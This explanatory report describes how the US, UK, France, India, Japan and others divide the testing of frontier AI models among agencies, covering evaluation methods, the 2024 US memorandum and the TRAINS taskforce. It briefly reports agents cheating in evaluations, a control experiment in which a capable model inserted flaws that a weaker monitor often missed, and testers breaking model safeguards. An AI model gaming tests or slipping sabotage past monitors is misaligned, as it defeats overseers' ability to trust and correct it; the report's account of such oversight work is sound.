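# How governments divide the safety testing of advanced AI models among their agencies

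## What is tested, and what there is to divide

An advanced AI model, or frontier model, is a general-purpose model whose abilities are at or near the best of its time. The same model can write software, answer chemistry questions, draft letters and operate other programs, so several public bodies have reason to test it. A new medicine goes to the medicines regulator and a new aircraft to the aviation authority, but one language model can concern a nuclear laboratory, a cyber defence agency, a bank supervisor and a privacy authority. Governments have divided the work among these bodies in different ways.

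The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first public institutes for testing advanced AI models in November 2023, around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Each was called the AI Safety Institute. The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and gave priority to crime and national security. The American institute sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was to stay within NIST (NIST, 2025). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September then announced an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with the president's preferred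 "Super Intelligence" (SI). By 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In this report, "CAISI" refers to the American institute under all three names.

No fixed line separates advanced models from ordinary ones, and no institute can test everything that companies release. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) named two factors in choosing which models to test, the amount of computing used to train a model and how accessible it would be. The institute regarded both as rough proxies. It also counted narrow systems as advanced AI if they were highly capable and could cause harm in their own field, though most of its effort has gone into large language models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers language models released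 between 2022 and October 2025.

A model may need testing again after release. UK AISI lists changes that call for reassessment, including a new web-search tool, further training for a specialist field, and a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Outsiders can also make a model more capable by building better software around it. A test therefore covers a model with the tools and safeguards it has on one date. Pre-deployment testing, done before the developer releases the model, can miss the effects of later changes.

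### What a test consists of

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The cheapest form is the automated question set, or benchmark. The tester collects questions with known answers, a program puts each one to the model, and a second program scores the replies. The tester can then compare the resulting percentage across models and years. In one early case, UK AISI put 101 microbiology questions to language models dating from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% over that period.

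The same methods can measure behaviour. The institute invented profiles of teenagers and asked a model to recommend careers. For a teenager interested in French and history with affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figure fell to 13%, and most of the other recommendations were to become a historian.

Question sets cover many topics in little depth, and the institute uses them as a guide to where specialists should look next. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in January 2026, also says that such tests cannot meet every objective, but recommends them to organisations short of time, expertise or money. A high score shows that a model can answer written questions correctly, but not whether a person could do anything dangerous with the answers.

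In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model do what it should not. When experts do it, they spend hours or days with the model, follow up weak points from the automated tests, and judge the replies themselves. A chemist can notice that a confident answer would fail in practice, which a scoring program may miss, but the result depends heavily on who took part. For some subjects, the people best able to judge an answer work with secret information, and an AI institute cannot simply hire them.

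Agent tasks test what a model can do as an agent, using tools such as a web browser or a command line to work through a series of steps toward a goal. Testers give the agent an assignment in a computer environment cut off from the outside and check whether it finishes. METR, a research organisation that worked with UK AISI in 2023, told an agent to steal the login details of a student who had volunteered as the target. The agent planned the attack, researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up the email account and the fake website. Results that old are now out of date. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* estimated that the length of some cyber tasks that AI systems complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months.

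An agent may complete a task by a route that the test's designers never intended. Its score then overstates the skill being tested, so somebody has to read through what the agent did. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in its evaluations of frontier models. The test environment also needs guarding, and CAISI has published practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, according to NIST.

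Uplift studies measure how much a model helps a person. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes them as tests in the style of a randomised controlled trial. The experimenter randomly splits volunteers into two groups, gives one the model and the other ordinary tools such as internet search, and sets both the same task. The uplift is the difference in how well the groups do. These studies come closest to answering the question that worries governments, which is whether a model would let someone cause harm who otherwise could not. They are also slow and hard to do well. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, found methodological problems at every stage, and recorded some remedies, including shared libraries of tasks.

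AI progress can quickly make test results out of date. In a 2025 trial by the research group Active Site, language models did not uplift novices doing virology work in a laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. A 2026 model gave correct advice where an older one had gone wrong. The 2025 result is therefore no reassurance about current models, though only a new trial could measure whether novices would now succeed in the laboratory. The UK government had meanwhile reported that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. That report need not conflict with the 2025 trial, since "laboratory work" covers tasks of very different difficulty.

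Safeguard tests examine the barriers around a model: its training to refuse certain requests, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the monitors that watch its activity. The tester tries to get past them and records how much skill and time it takes. In its early work with Faculty AI, UK AISI broke models' safeguards immediately with basic prompting, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. In some cases the safeguards did not trigger at all. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, developers now use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards. Testers cannot publish these results as freely as benchmark scores, because attackers could use any method that works.

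### Five jobs that share a name

People use "evaluation" to mean at least five different jobs, and those who disagree over which agency should do it often have different jobs in mind.

Safety research is the search for better ways to build or supervise AI, and it has been a core function of UK AISI since its founding. One of the institute's partners, Redwood Research, had a highly capable model write deliberately flawed code and a weaker model review it. The reviewer missed the flaws around half the time. The experiment tested a method of supervision rather than a product, and it was valuable for what developers and other researchers might do with it.

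Developing test methods and standards is NIST's traditional role. Its draft guide to automated benchmarks covers defining the objective, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary and is written for technical staff at companies that build or use AI, as well as for outside evaluators. NIST published a companion draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027.

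CAISI runs tests, which means applying such methods to particular models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the lead in assessing foreign systems and in unclassified evaluations of national security risks, mainly cyber attacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. It later assessed GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, which Z.ai had released on 16 June. A government needs no permission to test such models once they are public. To test a closed model before release, it needs either the developer's cooperation or a law, and CAISI relies on voluntary agreements.

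Deciding what follows from a test result requires authority that UK AISI says it does not have. The institute does not certify any system as safe, takes no responsibility for developers' release decisions, and states that it "is not a regulator". By contrast, the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model, and can impose fines.

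When a government checks an AI system it means to buy, it is acting as a customer. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for federal agencies, runs USAi, a platform on which agencies can try out AI systems. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced that CAISI would help GSA develop ways to measure performance, security and usefulness in officials' daily work. In purchasing, a "pre-deployment assessment" is one done before an agency starts using a product, which may already have been on public sale for months. A model that works well for a tax office can still give dangerous help to someone who wants to cause harm.

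In some older industries, one body does most of this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) draws the comparison with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose researchers crash cars into walls, analyse the data, share it with the public and set national standards. There is still a case for splitting the jobs in AI. Developers may be more willing to show an unfinished model to a tester that cannot punish them, and scientists who have to defend a regulatory decision may grow cautious about reporting uncertain findings. The drawback is that a tester that finds a serious problem has to rely on someone else to act on it.

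### Who could do the work

An AI institute has staff who know how to test advanced models, and usually a working relationship with the companies that build them. It can also publish, which gives outsiders some reason to trust it. It tends to lack legal power, and sometimes money. ABC News reported that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CAISI's legal basis is also weak. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill in June to write the centre into law.

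Intelligence and cyber agencies have knowledge that an open institute cannot hold. The US National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency in the defence department that also protects secret government systems, knows how capable foreign attackers operate and has cleared staff and classified computers for testing. Its secrecy, however, prevents the public from checking its conclusions. It also breaks into foreign systems, so it has its own interests in a model that is good at hacking. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian counterpart for cyber defence. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has a similar role but is part of an intelligence agency.

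Few people can write test questions about nuclear weapon design, because the writer has to know the right answer and American law confines much of that information to people with a clearance. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories have those people, along with secure facilities and decades of experimental data, but they have no general authority over AI companies. When the US institute formed its taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) in November 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* listed ten of the department's national laboratories as members, alongside the NSA, CISA and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

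Unlike most of these bodies, a sector regulator can block a product. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can keep a medical device off the market, including one built on a language model. It knows how patients come to harm, but its authority over AI is limited to medicine, and few regulators employ many people who could test an advanced model from scratch.

Privacy authorities have legal powers similar to those of sector regulators, but their reach is wider because personal data appears in every sector. In the European Union they are also guaranteed independence from ministers, which may matter a good deal when the government is promoting AI. In March 2023 Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT was offline there for about a month. Privacy authorities can ask where training data came from and whether a model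 reveals facts about real people, but they lack the mandate and the secret knowledge to judge how much a model would help someone make a nerve agent.

No agency has everything the testing requires, so governments divide the work in five ways. They choose one agency to coordinate the others and speak to developers, while the rest contribute expertise, as in the American memorandum of October 2024. They divide the work by hazard, giving nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks to the agencies that know each of them, and by sector, according to where people use a model, such as a hospital or a bank. They also separate open tests from classified ones, a division that became more important with the American order of June 2026, which relies on a secret threshold of hacking ability. Finally, they divide legal powers, so that some agencies may examine a model and others can compel its developer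 to change it or take it off the market.

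## A lead agency and its specialists: the United States plan of 2024

A lead agency coordinates the other agencies working on a problem and speaks for the government to AI developers, but it does not necessarily have power over either group. A sole authority has that power and makes the decisions itself, and other agencies contribute only when asked. In a committee of equals, the members decide by agreement and none speaks for the rest, so a company with a question has no obvious contact.

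On 24 October 2024, President Joe Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Its section 3.3 gave AI testing a lead agency. Such a memorandum is a president's written instruction to his own departments. It does not bind companies, and a later president can withdraw it. The memorandum mattered a good deal to CAISI because Congress had passed no law establishing the institute. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a senior official described the memorandum as the institute's "formal charter".

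### Who was to test what

Biden made CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, the government's main contact for private developers on testing. It was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before their release, covering cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", roughly how much a model can do without human direction. Where appropriate, it was also to test for risks to privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression, though Biden assigned no specialist agency to these. Biden's definition of a frontier model, which CSIS quotes, relied on public benchmarks or similar assessments and set no fixed score or amount of computing power.

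Nuclear risk was the exception to CAISI's lead, because the Energy Department led both the classified and unclassified tests. CAISI was therefore the developers' contact for a subject it did not test.

Other agencies were to supply classified tests in their own fields. The NSA, through its AI Security Center, would test how far a model could speed up hacking. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, would test for nuclear and radiological dangers. No single agency was in charge of testing for chemical and biological threats, so the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and CAISI were to write a joint plan for those classified tests, including how to keep anyone from mistaking them for weapons development. CISA had no tests of its own under section 3.3 but was to continue applying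 CAISI's guidance to critical infrastructure.

Any agency that ran or paid for a safety test of an AI system had to give CAISI the results within 30 days of finishing, as far as the rules on classified information allowed. If CAISI or another agency concluded that a model's abilities could seriously harm public safety, CAISI would be the main channel for telling the developer and recommending remedies. At least once a year, CAISI also had to report to the President, through the national security adviser, on what the tests had found, whether any remedies had worked, and whether the test methods were good enough. The Energy Department had to send the President a separate yearly report on nuclear risk.

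An agency deciding whether to buy an AI system could test it without going through CAISI, and CAISI had no part in judging whether a system suited military or intelligence work. But the 30-day rule contains no exception for purchases, so an agency that tested a product's safety before buying it would apparently have had to send CAISI the results.

Counted from 24 October 2024, the main deadlines fell on these dates:

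| Date | Agency | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | NSA | Be able to run rapid classified cyber tests |
| 21 February 2025 | Energy Department | Seek to have the same ability for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 22 April 2025 | CAISI | Seek to test at least two frontier models before release; give developers guidance; develop or recommend benchmarks |
| 22 April 2025 | Energy Department | Complete initial nuclear evaluations of a frontier model |
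| 22 May 2025 | Energy Department, Homeland Security and CAISI | Plan classified chemical and biological tests |
| 21 July 2025 | Energy Department | Start a pilot project for those tests |
| 21 July 2025 | CAISI and Energy Department | Send their first yearly reports to the President |

Biden left office on 20 January 2025, a month before the earliest of these deadlines. The day after the memorandum appeared, McKenzie (2024) pointed out in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* that most of its deadlines would fall to the next administration, which could decide how much of the memorandum to carry out.

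### The TRAINS taskforce

CAISI set up TRAINS, which it chairs, on 20 November 2024, less than four weeks after the memorandum. NIST presented the taskforce as a way to carry out Biden's instructions. The founding members included the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, and the defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military use of AI.

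The stated subjects of TRAINS included conventional military capabilities as well as the nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber threats that section 3.3 gave to particular agencies. Members were to contribute experts and equipment, develop new test methods and benchmarks together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The lead agency chaired the group, but NIST's announcement mentioned no authority to order a member to run a test, so TRAINS worked internally much like a committee of equals.

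The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten, sent Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Both were already doing other AI work there. Baweja expected the taskforce to let safety experts evaluate models before deployment and help determine whether anyone could use them for harmful activities.

In May 2026, when the taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that evaluators from across the government could take part in CAISI's tests and regularly gave feedback through TRAINS. Few other details are public. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted at the time that the taskforce had not disclosed which benchmarks it would use, and none of its joint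 risk assessments appears to be public, so it is hard to tell whether the members tested much together or mostly exchanged advice.

### One model's path through the plan

Suppose every agency has met its deadlines, and an American company offers CAISI a newly finished model on 1 August 2025. The company plans to release it on 15 September.

CAISI begins with unclassified tests. Its staff check whether the model can help with a cyber attack or a biological or chemical weapon, carry out malicious actions on its own, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. The company knows roughly what to expect because CAISI issued its guidance for developers in the spring.

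The company also agrees to classified testing. One copy of the model goes to the NSA, which Biden told to develop "rapid" tests without specifying a number of days. Another goes to the NNSA, which needs legal and technical arrangements to move it into a secure facility. If this takes until 11 August, the testers have until 10 September, because Biden allowed 30 days from a model's arrival for the NNSA's initial evaluation. They test the model largely as the company built it and, where appropriate, after extra training or other changes that could make it more capable. For chemical and biological weapons, the only classified facility is the Energy Department's new pilot project, and the memorandum sets no time limit for its results.

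Each agency then has another 30 days to report to CAISI. If the NNSA uses all of its time, CAISI receives the nuclear result on 10 October, 25 days after the model's release. An agency would presumably report an alarming result sooner, but the memorandum did not require it to, and the company had no duty to wait for the results before releasing the model.

Suppose that on 5 September the NSA finds that the model can break into a common type of industrial control system. CAISI passes the warning to the company and recommends a remedy, such as a filter on certain requests, though it may be unable to explain how the NSA ran its test. The company may add the filter, postpone the release or go ahead as planned. Section 3.3 gave neither CAISI nor the NSA any means of stopping the release. The finding would reach the President in CAISI's next yearly report, unless the national security adviser raised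 it sooner. If the Treasury later wanted to buy the model, its own staff would have to decide whether the model suited their work.

### The case for a lead agency

A company that deals with ten agencies separately has to negotiate access ten times, and each extra copy of an unreleased model increases the risk of theft. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, the American law professors Freeman and Rossi (2012) list inconsistent or duplicate demands on companies among the usual problems of dividing a field between agencies. A single contact should reduce these problems, although the company in the example above still had to let three agencies test its model.

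A single point of contact for developers is useful only if they choose to use it. All the testing in section 3.3 was voluntary for developers, and even CAISI's target of two models depended on their cooperation. The largest American developers have cooperated. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to testing in 2024, and in May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, according to NIST, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is more cooperation than one might expect from a voluntary arrangement, but these companies have many reasons to stay on good terms with the federal government, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a developer with something to hide would do. Relying on one contact is also risky, because if CAISI lost its funding or political support, the specialist agencies could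 lose their usual route to the models.

The second consideration is where the experts work. Nuclear weapon designers, intelligence officers and microbiologists work for different agencies, and a lead agency can draw on their expertise without moving them. Freeman and Rossi are sceptical of the main alternative, merging the relevant offices. Congress rarely agrees to mergers, and disputes between agencies can continue inside a merged one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress combined functions from more than 40 agencies in the Department of Homeland Security, yet disputes persisted over who was responsible for drug trafficking and immigration control.

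The experts stay in their own agencies, so the lead agency has no power over them. CAISI has a small budget and cannot give orders to the NSA or the Energy Department, which are vastly larger. Biden told both to work "in coordination with" or "in close coordination with" it. The effect of such a phrase depends on what happens to an agency that ignores it. Freeman and Rossi describe a range of consultation duties in American law. The Environmental Protection Agency "may consult" other agencies when it considers a pesticide, which probably changes little. But an agency whose project might threaten a protected species has to consult the federal wildlife agencies. If it disregards their advice, it risks penalties and defeat in court, so the consultation can work almost as a veto. Section 3.3 required coordination with CAISI but set no penalty for neglecting it, so CAISI could have done little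 more than complain to the White House.

CAISI's small staff is a handicap even when the other agencies are willing to cooperate. To interpret nuclear and cyber results together, CAISI needs someone who knows both fields well enough to recognise a badly designed test. Few people can do that, and the companies whose models CAISI tests also want to hire them.

American food safety is a discouraging precedent. Fifteen federal agencies share the work, but the Food and Drug Administration has the principal role and the Agriculture Department is responsible for meat and poultry. Congress's audit office reviewed the system in 2008 and found "inconsistent oversight, ineffective coordination, and inefficient use of resources". The system did not work well even though the Food and Drug Administration has far more staff and legal power than CAISI. However, the Food and Drug Administration's main job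 is to regulate most kinds of food, whereas Biden expressly asked CAISI to collect results and speak for the other agencies. The precedent is perhaps a better argument for appointing a real coordinator than against it.

### When two tests are better than one

Someone also has to compare the results. If CAISI rated a model's hacking ability as modest in an open test and the NSA rated it as high in a secret one, the NSA might have used harder targets or prompted the model better, or one of the agencies might have made a mistake. Only someone who could examine both tests could find out which. Under the 30-day rule, that person would have worked at CAISI, but the protections for classified information took priority, so CAISI might have received the NSA's conclusion without the supporting evidence. TRAINS partly solved this problem because members with the right clearances could discuss the details.

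This kind of comparison requires two agencies to test for the same thing, which can look like waste. Freeman and Rossi think "redundancy" is too crude a word for what agencies do when they share a field, and prefer "shared regulatory space". The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, adopted the phrase in a recommendation on coordination. Freeman and Rossi distinguish four cases: two agencies do essentially the same job, each does a related job in its own area, agencies with different missions have to cooperate on a task, or every agency has to approve before anything can happen.

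Memorandum 25 came closest to literal duplication in cyber testing, where CAISI and the NSA would both look for hacking ability. Nuclear and biological tests were related jobs in separate areas. Section 3.3 did not make a model's release depend on any agency's approval, which spared developers the delays that Freeman and Rossi associate with multiple vetoes.

The classic defence of duplication in government is political scientist Martin Landau's *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). Landau had been on an airliner whose rudder developed a fault. The pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft and landed safely, and Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are highly redundant. He thought government reformers were wrong to treat every overlap between offices as waste. He relied on a result by the mathematician John von Neumann,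 who had shown how to build a reliable system out of unreliable parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post about military purchasing, quotes Landau's version of the theorem, which "requires only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability".

Suppose each agency testing an AI model has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the tests are independent, the chance that every agency misses it is 20% with one agency, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. Each additional agency costs about as much as the last and cuts the remaining risk to a fifth of what it was. Landau also argued, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that an organisation with only the minimum number of parts could not detect error. A lone tester has no second result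 to compare with its own.

Independence is hard to achieve. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, explains that redundancy cannot reduce the probability of failure below the probability of a failure with a common cause. In AI testing, a common cause might be a company that gives every agency a weaker version of the model than the one it later releases. If there is a 5% chance that a common cause makes every agency miss the danger, the chance that *n* agencies all miss it becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ. That is 24% for one agency, about 9% for two and about 6% for three, and it never falls below 5% however many agencies test the model.

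A lead agency may add to the common causes, because if the members of TRAINS agree on one set of questions and all receive the model through CAISI, they are likely to share blind spots. Landau wanted competing approaches to run "both simultaneously and separately", which suggests that agencies should finish their own tests before seeing anyone else's results. The 30-day rule allowed for this, since it applied only to completed tests. Joint red-teaming, one of the stated tasks of TRAINS, fits less well with separate testing.

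More testers also produce more false alarms. If three independent agencies each wrongly flag 10% of harmless models, and the government passes on every warning, about 27% of harmless models will receive at least one. People may also test less carefully when they know that another agency is running its own test.

The overlap in cyber testing was probably still worthwhile, because the NSA had secret information about attackers that CAISI's open tests could not use. The plan looks weakest on nuclear risk, because the Energy Department was the only assigned tester and no other agency was likely to notice its mistakes. Two of the department's laboratories could have tested the same model separately to check each other's results, but Biden did not ask for that.

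### What survived

In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that he also ordered senior officials to end all of his predecessor's measures to regulate advanced models. Memorandum 25 carried out an instruction in the 2023 order and referred to that order repeatedly, but the memorandum remained in force for another sixteen months. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced it, along with its associated guidance.

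Trump's new memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Department, and its unclassified text has no equivalent of the 30-day rule. Biden had named one main contact for developers, whereas Trump told the agencies that help companies secure their AI to coordinate their dealings with industry "when practicable". The NSA now leads secret cyber testing, setting the threshold for dangerous hacking ability and deciding which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no qualified outsider can catch the agency's errors. Landau had a similar worry about organisations without overlap.

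By then, CAISI's role as the companies' contact also rested on an assignment from Commerce Secretary Lutnick. CAISI has continued to help produce tests for other agencies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026) reported on DualChem, a benchmark from the company Scale AI that should help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry.

Whether TRAINS still operates is less certain. The memorandum behind it is no longer in force, but there seems to have been no announcement that the taskforce has closed, and no public sign of its activity after May 2026. Geller (2026) reported in October, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, that CISA, a founding member of TRAINS, has no visible part in a newer White House task force on AI security.

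## Other ways to organise the work: one strong institute, a federation, or a research host

The American plan of 2024 left experts in their own agencies and gave a small institute the job of coordinating them. Other governments have mostly chosen one of three forms. A strong institute has its own testers, computers and budget, does most of the testing, and consults other agencies when it needs their knowledge. In a federation, existing bodies keep their staff and work together under a shared name. A hosted institute is a small team inside a larger organisation, such as a government laboratory or a university, which supplies staff, offices or administration.

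For several of these institutes, little is public beyond an organisation chart, which shows who is supposed to work together but not whether they do.

### A strong institute: the United Kingdom

UK AISI has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them in technical jobs, according to Kim Dong-won's ZDNet Korea article *Major Countries Strengthen AI Risk Checks* (2026). Lee Jeong-heon, a South Korean member of parliament, had collected figures on several countries' institutes to show how far South Korea's had fallen behind. His office put UK AISI's budget at about 121.6 billion won, nearly 14 times that of the South Korean institute. It also reported that UK AISI has priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion.

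Britain's AI Security Institute runs its own hacking tests, so it does not have to wait for an intelligence agency to supply them. In one comparison, it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Measuring a trend like this requires using comparable methods on many models over a long period, which is easier with a permanent team.

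UK AISI still relies on other parts of government. In February 2025, a minister told the UK Parliament that the institute would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Roughly speaking, UK AISI measures how much a model could help an attacker, and the NCSC helps organisations defend themselves. Models that act on their own make this division less clear. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the two bodies were studying how to respond to AI agent incidents, which could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

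The minister also named the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the defence ministry's science organisation, as a partner. Dstl has long experience of chemical and biological weapons, which UK AISI also covers, but the government seems to have published little about which organisation runs which tests.

Intelligence agencies contribute partly through the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government launched in November 2024. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* describes it as a public-private partnership whose members also include Oxford University, Queen's University Belfast and the Foreign Office. LASR studies risks to AI systems as well as risks from them. UK AISI can therefore draw on some intelligence expertise without employing the experts.

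The institute works more closely with the Home Office, the interior ministry. In 2025 the UK government announced a criminal misuse team that the two would run jointly. The government said the team's work would include looking for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make child sexual abuse images.

The institute has also changed departments. Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in his first week in office. On 22 July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that UK AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. Science went to the business department and online safety to the culture department. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, wrote that Burnham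 had scattered technology policy across government and that experts were divided over the changes. But UK AISI ended up closer to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office was issuing announcements about the institute's work by October, though the institute's website still named the old department at the end of November.

Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported in October that the government would give the institute an additional £120 million and spend £100 million on a national AI Biosecurity Lab. Some biological work may therefore be done outside the institute.

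Australia seems to have chosen a similar form on a much smaller scale. In November 2025 its government announced an AI Safety Institute within the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, with A$29.9 million in funding and an opening planned for early 2026. The institute was to have its own technical staff and advise existing regulators. By July 2026 Australia was a member of the international network of AI institutes, according to Japan's institute (J-AISI, 2026). The other evidence is mainly the original plan, which cannot show how well the institute tests models.

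### Federations: France and India

France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025 without creating a new legal entity. Its four members are LNE, the national metrology laboratory; ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency; Inria, the computer science research institute; and PEReN, a government unit of data specialists that supports the regulators of digital services (LNE, 2025). Indiplomacy reported at the launch that the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, leads the federation.

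France could start with people who already knew how to test AI, whereas a new institute would have had to recruit or train them. LNE had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and had completed over 1,500 evaluations of systems that process language or images or control robots. Most of those systems were presumably narrower than today's frontier models, but much of the method carries over, such as choosing a fair sample of tasks and estimating the error in a score.

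INESIA's members have worked together. ANSSI (2025) describes a crisis exercise about a cyber attack on an AI system. The exercise drew on a risk analysis that ANSSI led with help from Inria, LNE and PEReN, and that 19 countries co-signed. The privacy authority CNIL and the defence ministry's AI agency AMIAD, which are both outside INESIA, also took part in the analysis, so the cooperation may owe more to existing contacts than to the new institute. The work also concerned protecting AI systems from attackers, which is a different problem from testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. For that kind of testing, the public evidence on INESIA is little more than a list of its members and their specialities.

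India announced its institute on 30 January 2025, a day before France. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) describes a hub-and-spoke model. The hub belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the electronics and information technology ministry, and the spokes are research institutions, universities and private companies that take on projects. IndiaAI asked each partner to set up a "cell", an internal unit to do the work the hub assigns. The hub can change a partner's assignment as needs change.

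An Indian hub that allocates work could probably redirect a project more easily than a French coordinator could redirect a cybersecurity agency with duties of its own. But the French members are public bodies that will continue whatever happens to INESIA, while an Indian university cell could dissolve when its project ends or its lead researcher leaves.

Fears of bureaucracy also shaped India's choice of form. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2024), written before the launch, reported that some people in industry expected an institute to become one more office for companies to deal with. The essay attributed much of this scepticism to a belief that such institutes make rules, and asked why India needed to copy any foreign model. Mondaq's *India's AI Safety Institute* records a discussion in which several participants favoured central coordination combined with spokes, partly to bring in experts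 on agriculture and health care and to allow for regional differences. Their case is stronger for everyday uses of AI than for the most dangerous abilities, since a farming specialist is better able to judge advice about crops than an attempt to break into a power station. It is unclear how many of the planned cells now run tests, so the Indian design is hard to judge on results.

### Hosted institutes: Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada

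Japan's institute, J-AISI, opened in February 2024 with an unusually large group of ministries involved. Its July 2026 overview lists twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations. The Cabinet Office leads a council that reviews government policy on AI safety. Below the council, a steering committee under the institute's director assesses the institute's projects. The secretariat is part of IPA, an information technology agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, and has separate teams for strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security.

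The other four organisations, AIST, NICT, RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics (NII), are research bodies that carry out joint studies with J-AISI and give it advice and information. J-AISI (2025) lists who works on which subjects. AIST works on guidelines and standards. NII has one project on automated red-teaming over several turns of a conversation and another on fully open Japanese language models. RIKEN studies why attacks on AI systems succeed and how machine guidance could make people's decisions fairer. IPA itself handles data quality and a survey of security trends.

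Much of J-AISI's own output consists of guides, including one for people who plan evaluations, one on red-teaming methods and one on responding to incidents. A working group drawn mainly from private companies prepares material on particular uses such as health care and robotics. This fits J-AISI's stated role of supporting public and private initiatives. Its organisation chart includes an evaluation team but does not show how many advanced models the team has tested or how deeply. J-AISI shares its executive director, Akiko Murakami, with the insurance company Sompo Holdings, where she is group chief data officer.

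The way Japan organises the work may be changing as funding grows. Lee reports that its institute has 31 staff and aims to have 60 in 2026 and about 200 in the longer term. Lee also reports that a supplementary budget raised related spending to more than 80 billion won. With 200 people, the institute would be as large as the British one is now, though Lee does not say how many of them would be testers.

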